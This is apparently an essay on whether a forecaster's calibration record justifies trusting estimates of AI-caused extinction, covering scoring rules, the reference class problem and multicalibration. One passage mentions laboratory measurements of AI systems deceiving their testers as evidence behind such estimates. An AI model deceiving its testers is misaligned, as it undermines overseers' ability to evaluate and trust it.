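# Whether a good forecasting record justifies trust in an estimate of AI extinction risk

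## Calibration and the argument from a forecaster's record

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, often called "p(doom)" in the field, range from well under 1% to more than 95%. They come from researchers, company heads and professional forecasters. Nobody can derive such an estimate by counting past cases, because there are none. But some forecasters have answered many questions about elections, wars and epidemics, and the probabilities they gave matched how often the events happened.

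According to the calibration argument, such a record gives weight to the same people's estimates of AI extinction risk. If events they gave a 10% chance have happened about 10% of the time wherever anyone could check, then a 10% estimate of extinction risk probably means something close to 10% too. The opposing argument, the track-record demand, is that an extinction estimate deserves weight only if its author has shown skill at estimates of that kind, and nobody has. Both arguments depend on what counts as a good record, so the term needs a precise definition.

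### How forecasts are scored

A forecasting question names an event and a deadline, as in "Will Congress impeach the president before the end of the year?" The forecaster gives a probability and can usually revise it as news comes in. After the deadline, whoever runs the question resolves it, which means ruling whether the event happened, by criteria written beforehand. The forecast is then scored against the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

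A single resolved question is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. Someone who gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened may have misjudged it or been unlucky. Calibration is therefore measured over a set of forecasts, by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes the usual test, which checks, for example, whether events given about an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. The paper applies this test to rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. When a leading European weather model gave rain a chance between 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time. When the model gave between 17% and 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time. So the model tended to overstate the chance of rain. But there were only 86 forecasts, and checks of this size are unreliable.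 For another of the methods the paper examines, sorting the same forecasts into nine, ten or eleven groups gave drastically different results.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that the events in some set happen 30% of the time. Ana says 30% for every one of them. Ben studies them more closely and says 10% for half and 50% for the other half, and the events in each half happen as often as he said. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben shows discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities, on average, to the events that happen than to those that do not. As *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out, a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, as Ana does, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

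The difference shows up in their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Ana's gap is 0.7 on the 30% of cases where the event happens and 0.3 on the rest, so her score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Ben scores 0.09 on his 10% cases and 0.25 on his 50% cases, for an average of 0.17.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into parts, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the formulas. Write f(p) for how often the event happened when the forecaster said p, and b for how often it happened overall. Then

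Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

where

- calibration error is the average of (p − f(p))²,
- discrimination is the average of (f(p) − b)²,
- uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

Statisticians call the calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and Ben's is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21.

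Siegert also gives a case where poor calibration outweighs good discrimination. The events again happen 30% of the time overall, but they come in six equally common kinds, with true chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gets five kinds exactly right and says 100% for the sixth, where the truth is 55%. The calibration error is then 0.034 and the discrimination 0.029, so overconfidence about one kind of event makes the total slightly worse than Ana's 0.21, despite exact forecasts for the other five. Discrimination is also not worth much alone. The term ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, so forecasts that are always exactly backwards get the best possible discrimination score along with the worst possible calibration error.

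The other common measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Statisticians often flip its sign so that, as with the Brier score, lower is better. With the sign flipped, Ana scores 0.61 and Ben 0.51. The two measures penalize confident errors differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log penalty rises to 6.9. A forecast of zero gets an infinite log penalty. Both measures are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what she believes.

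### The estimates in circulation

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set his figure beside others, including a 10–20% chance of extinction from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a risk "as high as 20%" from Elon Musk. Hubinger's estimate has a defined outcome and a date, but many of the numbers that people quote alongside it lack one or both, and they change as people repeat them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about his p(doom) by giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no date and did not mention extinction. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026)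 cited that report for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly shortened Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

Some warnings don't include a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Loss of control is also a different outcome from extinction.

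Groups of forecasters define their outcomes more carefully, but often the outcome is not extinction. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting team with a strong tournament record, asked eleven of its members about a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute has since asked four leading AI models a similar question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports median answers of 5% or 10% to three versions of an extinction-type question, which differed in details such as the time limit.

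Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He is included here because of the argument he attaches to that estimate.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Outcome | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
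| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | no date | Axios |
| Alexander | 20% | AI destroys all humans | 2100 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
| Samotsvety members | 25% (range 3–91.5%) | misaligned AI takeover, if no other catastrophe comes first | 2100 | Samotsvety |
| Expert panel, median | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
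| Four AI models, median | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The rows measure different things, but some of them limit what others can consistently be. Extinction would also count as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so an expert who gives the catastrophe 2% by 2050 cannot consistently give extinction more than 2% by then. Hubinger's figure is over 10%, and for an earlier date, so the disagreement is real and does not come from loose wording. It may partly concern the speed of AI progress. When the institute told its experts to assume rapid progress up to 2030, their medians for the catastrophe rose to 1%, 5% and 10%; when it told them to assume slow progress, the medians fell to 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Even the medians under rapid progress are well below the estimates of some people closest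 to the technology. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "in some circles" not an extreme position, though he is too uncertain to defend any particular view.

### Why an extinction estimate cannot be scored

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If AI does kill everyone, nobody will be left to resolve the question. If people are still alive in 2101, the question resolves "no", which the first forecaster considered 99% likely and the second 90%. The ratio of those probabilities, 0.99/0.90, favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. A reader who began evenly split between the two forecasters would end up at about 52 to 48 after waiting most of a century. The forecasters' Brier penalties would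 be 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference too small to notice among the scores of a few dozen ordinary questions.

Scoring extinction forecasts is slow and yields weak evidence, and it can also reward dishonesty. A proper scoring rule normally rewards honesty because the forecaster can be penalized whichever outcome occurs, but an extinction forecast can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. If the true chance of extinction is p and the forecaster states x, her expected penalty under a quadratic rule is (1 − p)x², which is lowest at x = 0 whatever the value of p. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore say zero even if she believed the chance was 50%.

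Survival does count heavily against very high estimates, provided they come with a date. If someone had given extinction by 2100 a 95% chance, survival to that date would favour the 1% forecaster by 0.99/0.05, or about 20 to 1. But the figure of over 95% that Shendruk lists for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no date, so no particular year of survival would refute it. A forecast of a lesser catastrophe could be scored even if the catastrophe happened. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could count that outcome against a forecaster who had given it a 0.3% chance.

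### The demand for a track record

If the estimate will never receive a usable score, we can judge the forecaster only by her other scores. The best-known argument that those scores are not enough is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic. She can count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. She can reason from a trusted model, as scientists partly can with asteroid impacts. Failing both, she can offer a subjective judgment and ask people to trust it because her earlier judgments turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar cases and no trusted model for AI extinction, so only her record is left to support her estimate.

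They argue that "there is no evidence of any forecaster's skill at estimating AI x-risk" (existential risk), because past questions were too unlike this one. Skill at predicting elections, for example, would not make someone's forecast of an alien landing more credible. They add that scores barely penalize gross overestimates of rare events, and that long-range forecasts take too long to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is empirical and concerns public policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that an unexplained number from a clever forecaster is not a reason. They do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they say they largely agree with Alexander's defence of the practice. They also call the appeal to past performance invaluable in geopolitics, and accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones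 well will probably go on doing so. Shendruk likewise objects to being asked "to trust the source, not the method", but goes further and dismisses the number itself as a hunch expressed as a percentage.

The demand for demonstrated skill applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If nobody has shown skill at this kind of question, then nobody has earned trust in an estimate of one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof is heavier for high estimates, because people use them to justify restrictions. That may be right as a principle of government, but a rule about who must argue first is not evidence about the size of the risk.

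### Alexander's argument from Samotsvety

Alexander wrote his essay to answer a cruder objection, that probability applies only to things like urns and coins and "20% by 2100" is therefore meaningless. He replies by asking what Samotsvety is better at than the rest of us.

The team is certainly better than most forecasters at some kinds of question. It came first in the 2020 season of INFER, a forecasting tournament formerly called CSET-Foretell, with a relative score of −0.912, where lower is better and the runner-up had −0.062. It won again in 2021, with −3.259 against −0.889. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* also lists individual members' Brier scores on the public site Good Judgment Open, mostly between 63% and 82% of the median forecaster's. Alexander wrote in an earlier piece that if tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, "the science has spoken", and Samotsvety quotes that piece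 on its home page.

Suppose a client asks the team whether Joe Biden will be impeached, and the team answers 17%. Alexander lists what is special about that number. Things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. Prediction markets, experts and other top forecasters would independently arrive at a similar number. The team updates it in the right direction, and by sensible amounts, when news arrives. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander says that a number with all these properties is what anyone should mean by the chance of the event, though he lets readers with a metaphysical objection call it a "shmrobability". He gives a 66% shmrobability that people will land on Mars before 2050 and a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, and he asks the reader to treat shmrobabilities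 exactly like probabilities.

That last step is hasty. The 17% had its special properties because of who produced it and because questions about impeachment resolve, whereas the 20% comes from another person and concerns another subject, on which there is no prospect of resolution. The argument does show that 20% is a *meaningful* thing to say, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not dispute. But it gives the reader reason to *believe* 20% only if the properties on the list carry over, and at least one of them clearly does not.

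Forecasters with good records disagree widely about AI risk, so a good record does not determine an answer. Samotsvety's members put the probability of AI takeover by 2100 at anywhere from 3% to 91.5%, and the odds at the two ends differ by a factor of about 350. Their estimates of existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070, ranged from 4% to 98%. The team's headline figure of 25% is the average after dropping the highest and lowest answers. The corresponding figure was 14% among the five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster, a person selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, though extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover.

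The team member who compiled the forecasts seems to have recognized this. In ranking whom to defer to on AI risk, he puts individuals with good judgment who have spent "a ton of time" on the subject first and Samotsvety's aggregate second. Alexander also concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment. He maintains only that a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held view.

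### The argument in steps

Neither Alexander nor Samotsvety lays the calibration argument out in full. A version strong enough to meet the track-record demand would go like this:

1. The forecaster's scored record is good.
2. The record reflects a general method of weighing evidence, and not luck or knowledge of particular subjects.
3. The forecaster's extinction estimate comes from that method.
4. The method stays calibrated for small probabilities, for long horizons and for AI.
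5. So the estimate deserves weight.

For Samotsvety, the first premise is about as secure as a premise of this kind can be, but the evidence for it is partly indirect. Ranks and relative Brier scores mix calibration with discrimination, so they show that the team beat its rivals but don't directly show that events it gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. The team also won two seasons in a row, which makes luck an unlikely explanation and so supports the second premise.

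The third is less obvious than it looks. Most of the team had read or at least skimmed a long report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and they discussed it over a few weekly meetings. They then gave estimates but, for lack of time, no written reasons. Tournament forecasters are good partly because they revise their forecasts as evidence comes in and later find out how accurate they were. An estimate made without revision or feedback may not come from the same method, even if it comes from the same people.

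Ana's case shows why the argument needs the fourth premise. Her 30% forecasts were perfectly calibrated over the whole set, even though they were 20 points too high on half the cases and 20 points too low on the other half, and she could not have worked out from her calibration which half a case was in. Similarly, a forecaster whose 10% forecasts come true a tenth of the time may be far too high on one recognisable kind of question and too low on another, with the errors cancelling out. If extinction by AI belongs to a kind on which she errs, we cannot learn that from her overall record.

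However, the conclusion is modest, so the fourth premise does not have to hold exactly. If events like this one happened anywhere from 3% to 30% of the time when a forecaster gave them a 10% chance, she would still be worth listening to. The critics deny that her record supports even that much accuracy on such questions.

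## Which set of past judgments an extinction estimate belongs to

A forecasting record describes a set of forecasts, but an extinction estimate is a single forecast. A defender of the calibration argument has to reason roughly that, since 5% of the events a forecaster calls 5% likely happen, and she calls AI extinction 5% likely, AI extinction has about a 5% chance. This kind of reasoning is common and often right. An insurer who knows that 2% of a town's drivers crash each year, and knows nothing else about a new customer, should put the customer's chance of crashing at 2%. If the insurer then learns that the customer is nineteen, and that nineteen-year-olds crash more often, the insurer should stop using the town's figure. The inference works only while nothing we know about the case distinguishes it from the rest of the set.

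Take a forecaster who has given a 10% chance to 1,000 events, most of them political.

| Subject | Forecasts at 10% | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 900 | 80 | 8.9% |
| Technology | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but technology events happen twice as often as she predicts. A client who asks her about a new technology should therefore read her 10% as 20%, but will take it at face value if they have seen only the bottom row, which covers all her forecasts together.

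Her overall score barely reflects the fault. Her Brier score on the 1,000 forecasts is 0.0900, and it would have been 0.0889 if she had said 8.9% for the political events and 20% for the technological ones. The fault is visible in the breakdown only because there are 100 technology questions. If there were ten, and two events happened instead of the expected one, nobody could tell her fault from bad luck, because a forecaster who was right to say 10% would see two or more out of ten happen about a quarter of the time.

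We could divide the technology questions further, into those about AI and then those about harm from AI. Each division may give a different frequency, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a puzzle from legal philosophy. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we class him as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (With these exact numbers he must have paid, since nine scouts and two Canadians would otherwise make eleven payers, but the numbers can be changed to avoid this and keep the puzzle.) The usual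 advice, which goes back to Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable data, but here scouts and Canadians both fit that description and give different chances.

### Judgments in place of events

The critics' first complaint about extinction estimates is that there are no similar events to count. A defender can accept this and count the forecaster's past judgments instead. A 10% estimate belongs with everything else the forecaster has called 10% likely, and many of those outcomes are known. The forecasts may cover subjects as different as impeachments, ceasefires and oil prices, but they all come from the person whose judgment we are assessing. Alexander makes this kind of claim in Astral Codex Ten when he says that events Samotsvety considers 17% likely happen about 17% of the time.

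Assessing a forecaster by her past judgments improves on counting past events, because it explains how anyone can reasonably trust her on a question she has not met before. But judgments, like events, can be grouped in many ways. A 10% extinction estimate belongs with her other 10% forecasts, her forecasts about technology, her forecasts that look more than ten years ahead, and the forecasts she made with no prospect of feedback.

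In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide belief and action, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He divides it into a metaphysical problem and an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is how an event can have a probability at all if the number changes with the class. Hájek answers that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. There is a probability that John Smith lives to 61 *given that* he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and we don't need to look for an unconditional one. The epistemological problem is which condition we should use, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

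The same holds for the forecaster in the table. Events she called 10% likely happened 10% of the time, but the ones about technology happened 20% of the time. Both figures are correct, and the client still has to decide which to use for extinction. Treating the estimate as a pure degree of belief, which only has to fit with the forecaster's other beliefs, would avoid this choice but make 1% and 95% equally acceptable. Other people would then have no reason to prefer one number, which the calibration argument was supposed to give them.

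A very similar problem arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), object that the theory must identify the process clearly enough to be assessed. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone's belief that she is looking at a computer. The process behind it can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at that place and time. The broadest description groups a clear view in daylight with a glimpse through fog. The narrowest may cover just one belief, and then the process is 100% reliable if the belief is true and 0% if it is false, so its reliability no longer explains anything.

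The calibration argument is a form of reliabilism, since it treats a probability as justified if the process that produced it is reliable. The process behind Samotsvety's AI takeover estimate can be described broadly, as forecasting by Samotsvety, which has a long record, or narrowly, as forecasting by Samotsvety about AI takeover after a few weekly discussions, which has none. Defenders choose the broad description and critics the narrow one, and we can't determine from the record who is right.

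Several philosophers have tried to define reliability for degrees of belief, or credences. Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) that a 10% credence, unlike a belief, is neither true nor false, so we cannot just count how many credences turn out true. Jeff Dunn proposes that a process is reliable if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the propositions to which it gives a 10% credence are true, and likewise for other values. Tang judges a credence by how likely its ground, the evidence on which it rests, makes the proposition. Richard Pettigrew argues in *What is justified credence?* (2017) that these two theories agree about which credences are justified, but that neither explains why we should care about having justified ones. He offers a third theory to explain this, and it agrees with the other two about which credences those are.

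None of this settles how broadly to describe the process, but Tang's emphasis on grounds does suggest a better way to sort a forecaster's record, which is by what each forecast was based on. A forecaster's estimate about an impeachment rests on past impeachments, the number of seats each party holds and the week's news. The same forecaster's extinction estimate rests mostly on arguments about what future AI systems will be able to do and what they will aim at. The most informative past forecasts would then be those that also rested on long arguments with little data, whatever their subject. These are a small part of the forecaster's full record, but some exist and somebody could compile them.

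### Forecasts as outputs of a method

Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, rebuilds the idea of probability around sets of forecasts. On his account, a probability is the output of a prediction method. The method selects a few facts to represent the situation, then applies a rule that turns them into a number. For example, a weather service measures temperature and pressure and enters them into a computer model. A doctor notes that a patient carries a certain gene and looks up how many women with that gene developed cancer. Höltgen thinks human forecasters do something similar, though he admits it is hard to treat a person as a stable mathematical function.

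Calibration then belongs to a finite set of forecasts. If the forecasts are p₁, …, p_d and the outcomes are y₁, …, y_d, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, the forecasts are calibrated on that set when

p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d

A forecaster is calibrated on a set of events when the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. In the table above, they add up to 100 over the whole set, and 100 events happened. On politics they add up to 90, but 80 events happened, and on technology they add up to 10, but 20 happened. So whether the forecaster is calibrated depends on the set. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem need not be a problem, because we can choose a method that we can expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

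He also proves a result about when past calibration is a guide to future calibration, which implies that a long, well-calibrated record is hard to get by luck. If d forecasts are drawn at random from a large population, the sample's average calibration error will fall short of the population's by ε or more in at most exp(−dε²/2) of possible samples. For example, if a forecaster's probabilities are 20 points too high on average over the whole population, at most about a tenth of samples of 200 forecasts would show an error under 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would.

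As Höltgen notes, the result applies only if the scored forecasts are a fair sample of the population. Tournament questions are not a fair sample of any population that includes human extinction. Organisers pick questions they can resolve, usually soon, so an extinction question had no chance of entering the scored record. Höltgen's theorem is a good reason to trust a forecaster on her next hundred tournament questions, but to trust her extinction estimate we need a further reason to think that the unscored questions resemble the scored ones.

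His account raises a second difficulty, about stakes. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you one unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without it causes three. You should then carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on days above that threshold and on days below it, your total annoyance over the year will be exactly what the forecasts implied. This works because many days have the same stakes. Höltgen shows that, in general, acting on probabilities produces the expected results if they are calibrated on each set of events with equal stakes.

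Almost nothing has the same stakes as human extinction, so a set of judgments with matching stakes may contain only the extinction estimate. In a set with one member, the probabilities can add up to the number of events only if the single probability is 0 or 1, so a 10% estimate fails this test whether or not extinction happens. Höltgen accepts this, writing that a single prediction has little meaning on its own and that calibration is too much to hope for with only a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment. He suggests more caution in such cases than the probabilities alone would recommend, and perhaps ranges instead of exact numbers.

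However, Höltgen thinks individuals can still use probabilities. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, he thinks she was right to treat that as her own risk, even though doctors who classified patients differently might have given her another number. She was one person, but the number presumably came from statistics on many women with the same mutation. On his account, an extinction estimate can likewise draw support from other estimates produced by the same method, but its defender has to show which estimates those are.

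### How a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated

A calibrated record need not show any knowledge of the subject, though we have assumed so far that it does. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that there is a procedure for announcing a chance of rain each day that will almost surely become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The procedure uses no meteorology, only the past announcements and whether it rained on each day.

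The forecaster must randomise. If she follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make it rain on every day when she announces a chance below 50% and on no other day, so each of her announcements is wrong by at least 50 points. In the theorem, the opponent can therefore know everything except how her random choices will come out.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature:

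1. Fix the number of days. Nature chooses the weather, possibly at random, and the forecaster tries to keep her calibration error small.
2. If she knew the probabilities with which Nature chooses, she could work out each day's chance of rain given the weather so far, round it, and announce it. Over enough days her calibration error would be small.
3. So she has a good reply to every strategy that Nature could reveal in advance. By the minimax theorem of game theory, she must then also have one randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.
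4. She can use that strategy without knowing anything about Nature's choice.

This shows that a strategy exists but doesn't identify one. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster 1999) gives one that fits in a few lines. Suppose the forecaster uses ten labels: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Each stands for a range ten points wide. Every morning she checks how often it has rained on the past days with each label. If the frequency for some label lies within its range, or she has never used that label, she announces it. If every label is off, she looks for two neighbouring labels where it has rained too often on the lower label's days and too seldom on the upper label's days. Such a pair always exists, because the lowest range starts at zero and the highest ends at 100%. If both of those labels are off, it must have rained too often on the 5% days and too seldom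 on the 95% days, so the error must switch direction somewhere in between. She then chooses between the two neighbours at random, with odds that depend on the size of their errors.

To see why this works, suppose the pair is 35% and 45%, whose ranges meet at 40%, and the two errors are equally large, so she tosses a fair coin. If it rains, announcing 45% reduces the error on the 45% days, while announcing 35% increases the error on the 35% days by the same amount. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. Either way, the expected gain and loss cancel, so the errors don't tend to build up, and as a share of all days they shrink to within the width of the labels. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best guaranteed rate at which the error shrinks for randomised forecasts is in general one over the square root of the number of forecasts,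 so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many forecasts.

Stricter tests of the same kind don't help much. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can almost always pass it too.

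Tournament forecasters presumably don't choose at random between 35% and 45%, but the theorem means we can't infer from calibration alone that a forecaster understands anything, let alone that her understanding extends to AI. The natural reply is that the ignorant forecaster lacks discrimination, as Ana did when she said 30% for every event. For this reason, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that we should test experts by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone.

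The reply works against the coin-tosser, who would not have won Samotsvety's two tournaments. Comparison with rivals also helps with Sandroni's result, since a forecaster who doesn't know what her rivals will say doesn't fully know the test. Foster and Vohra cite work by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showing that a fairly simple comparison can identify the informed expert out of two. But that guarantee holds only if one of them is informed. Foster and Vohra also cite a result showing that if no competitor knows the truth, each can produce false forecasts that pass.

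Discrimination is also measured across a whole set of forecasts. The forecaster in the table might discriminate only on political questions. She could say 10% for every technology question, with no idea which should get a higher probability, and still win a tournament in which nine questions out of ten were political. So the reply supports the claim that her record reflects real skill, but leaves open whether she has any skill on questions like extinction.

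### Calibration within many groups

One remedy is to require calibration within each group of questions that might matter, which computer scientists call multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 out of concern for fairness, because a model that predicts illness accurately for a whole population may be very inaccurate for a minority within it. Roth and Tolbert restate the idea in terms of reference classes. A model is consistent with a class, to within a tolerance ε, if its average prediction for the members of the class is within ε of how often the event happens among them. It is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a chosen list. The classes may overlap, so the list could include technology questions, long-range questions and questions to which the model assigns 20%.

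A simple way to correct the predictions is to find a class on the list where they are off, shift the predictions in that class, and repeat. Each correction lowers the Brier score by roughly ε² times the class's share of cases. Since the score can't go below zero, the process must stop. In our example, the technology forecasts make up a tenth of the set and are off by 10 points, so correcting them lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. Correcting the political forecasts by about one point lowers it by another 0.0001, which brings the score from 0.0900 to 0.0889 in total.

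Every correction needs resolved cases, because we have to know how often the events in the class happened. The rarer the rarest class on the list is, the more data we need, and if a class has no resolved cases, no amount of data from the other classes is enough. Foster and Hart's related method improves one forecaster's numbers as she goes along by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when she gave that forecast. If her 70% events have happened 40% of the time, we would read her next 70% as 40%. This method also needs earlier occasions. To correct her extinction estimate, we would need earlier extinctions or, at least, earlier questions on which her errors were likely to be similar.

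Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic than this may suggest, but about a different situation. They consider two models that fit all the available data but give different predictions in many individual cases. Across the cases where the first model's prediction is clearly higher than the second's, the average outcome can't match both models, so at least one of them is wrong there and we can correct it. Repeating this brings the models' predictions closer together. In one illustration, two fairly accurate models end up within five points of each other on 95% of cases, which takes about 34,000 resolved cases. So the more predictions we have, the less the reference class problem matters. But Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the method can't resolve a disagreement about a single case. If two forecasters put extinction at 1% and 10% but agree on everything else, they differ on only one question,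 and it has no outcome to average.

### Whether novel questions form a class

*Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, makes the most direct case against grouping an extinction estimate with a forecaster's past judgments. It grants the defenders more than most critics do, accepting Alexander's point that when a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, her record on hundreds of other 17% forecasts makes the number useful. Calibration is a property of her overall forecasting policy, not of any one estimate. But she earned it on questions with short horizons, a history of similar events and a chance to correct course. There are no comparable predictions for p(doom), so her calibration on elections "tells us nothing" about her number for an unprecedented event.

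The essay also cites Hájek on the reference class problem. AI extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and there is no principled way to choose. That is a fair point, but the problem applies to every single event, including the ceasefire, which could count as a negotiation, a stage in a civil war or a dispute over territory. If having several possible classes made a forecast worthless, the 17% ceasefire forecast would be worthless too. The essay asks what outcome would show a 30% estimate of doom to be wrong, but no single outcome would refute the 17% forecast either. The two cases differ because the extinction estimate lacks a set of comparable predictions, but the essay asserts this without considering which sets might qualify.

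A better argument in the essay is that AI researchers have no tested model for getting from their evidence, such as measurements of how often an AI system deceives its testers in a laboratory, to a probability of extinction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could combine hospitalisation rates and the severity of cases in models of how many infected people would die, and then check the models against actual deaths. In Höltgen's terms, the AI forecaster has plenty of facts from which to build a representation, but nobody has checked the rule that turns that representation into a number.

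In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use an example to argue against assuming that forecasting skill transfers from one kind of question to another. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections announces "without any evidence" that aliens will land within a year, and they say we wouldn't change our minds. The forecaster has no reference class for estimating the chance of a landing, and we likewise have none for judging her skill at predicting one.

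The example is less decisive than it looks. Most of us would start by giving an alien landing within a year a tiny probability, perhaps one in a billion. Even if her announcement were a thousand times more likely if aliens were coming than if they weren't, we should still end up at only about one in a million. So we can give her record a good deal of weight and still not believe her. The example also has her make the announcement "without any evidence", which means she did not use the method that earned her the record. A defender of the calibration argument would reject the announcement on that ground alone. A fair test of the argument would have her study the question for weeks in her usual way and come back with 3%. Many people would find that worrying, though they might first ask what she had based it on.

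Narayanan and Kapoor write that, to the extent that anyone trusts extinction estimates, they should trust those of forecasting experts over those of AI experts, because past research found that subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. This advice assumes that some skill carries over from ordinary questions to extinction, so it doesn't treat a record on other subjects as entirely worthless.

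The defenders' best answer to both critics is that novel questions form a class, and that some questions in it have resolved. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", uses the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro. No country had ever left, but an exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock says the same of the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. On this view, a large part of a good forecaster's skill is finding useful comparisons for events that seem to have none. If a forecaster's 10% forecasts on such questions come true about 10% of the time, her extinction estimate belongs to a class with a record.

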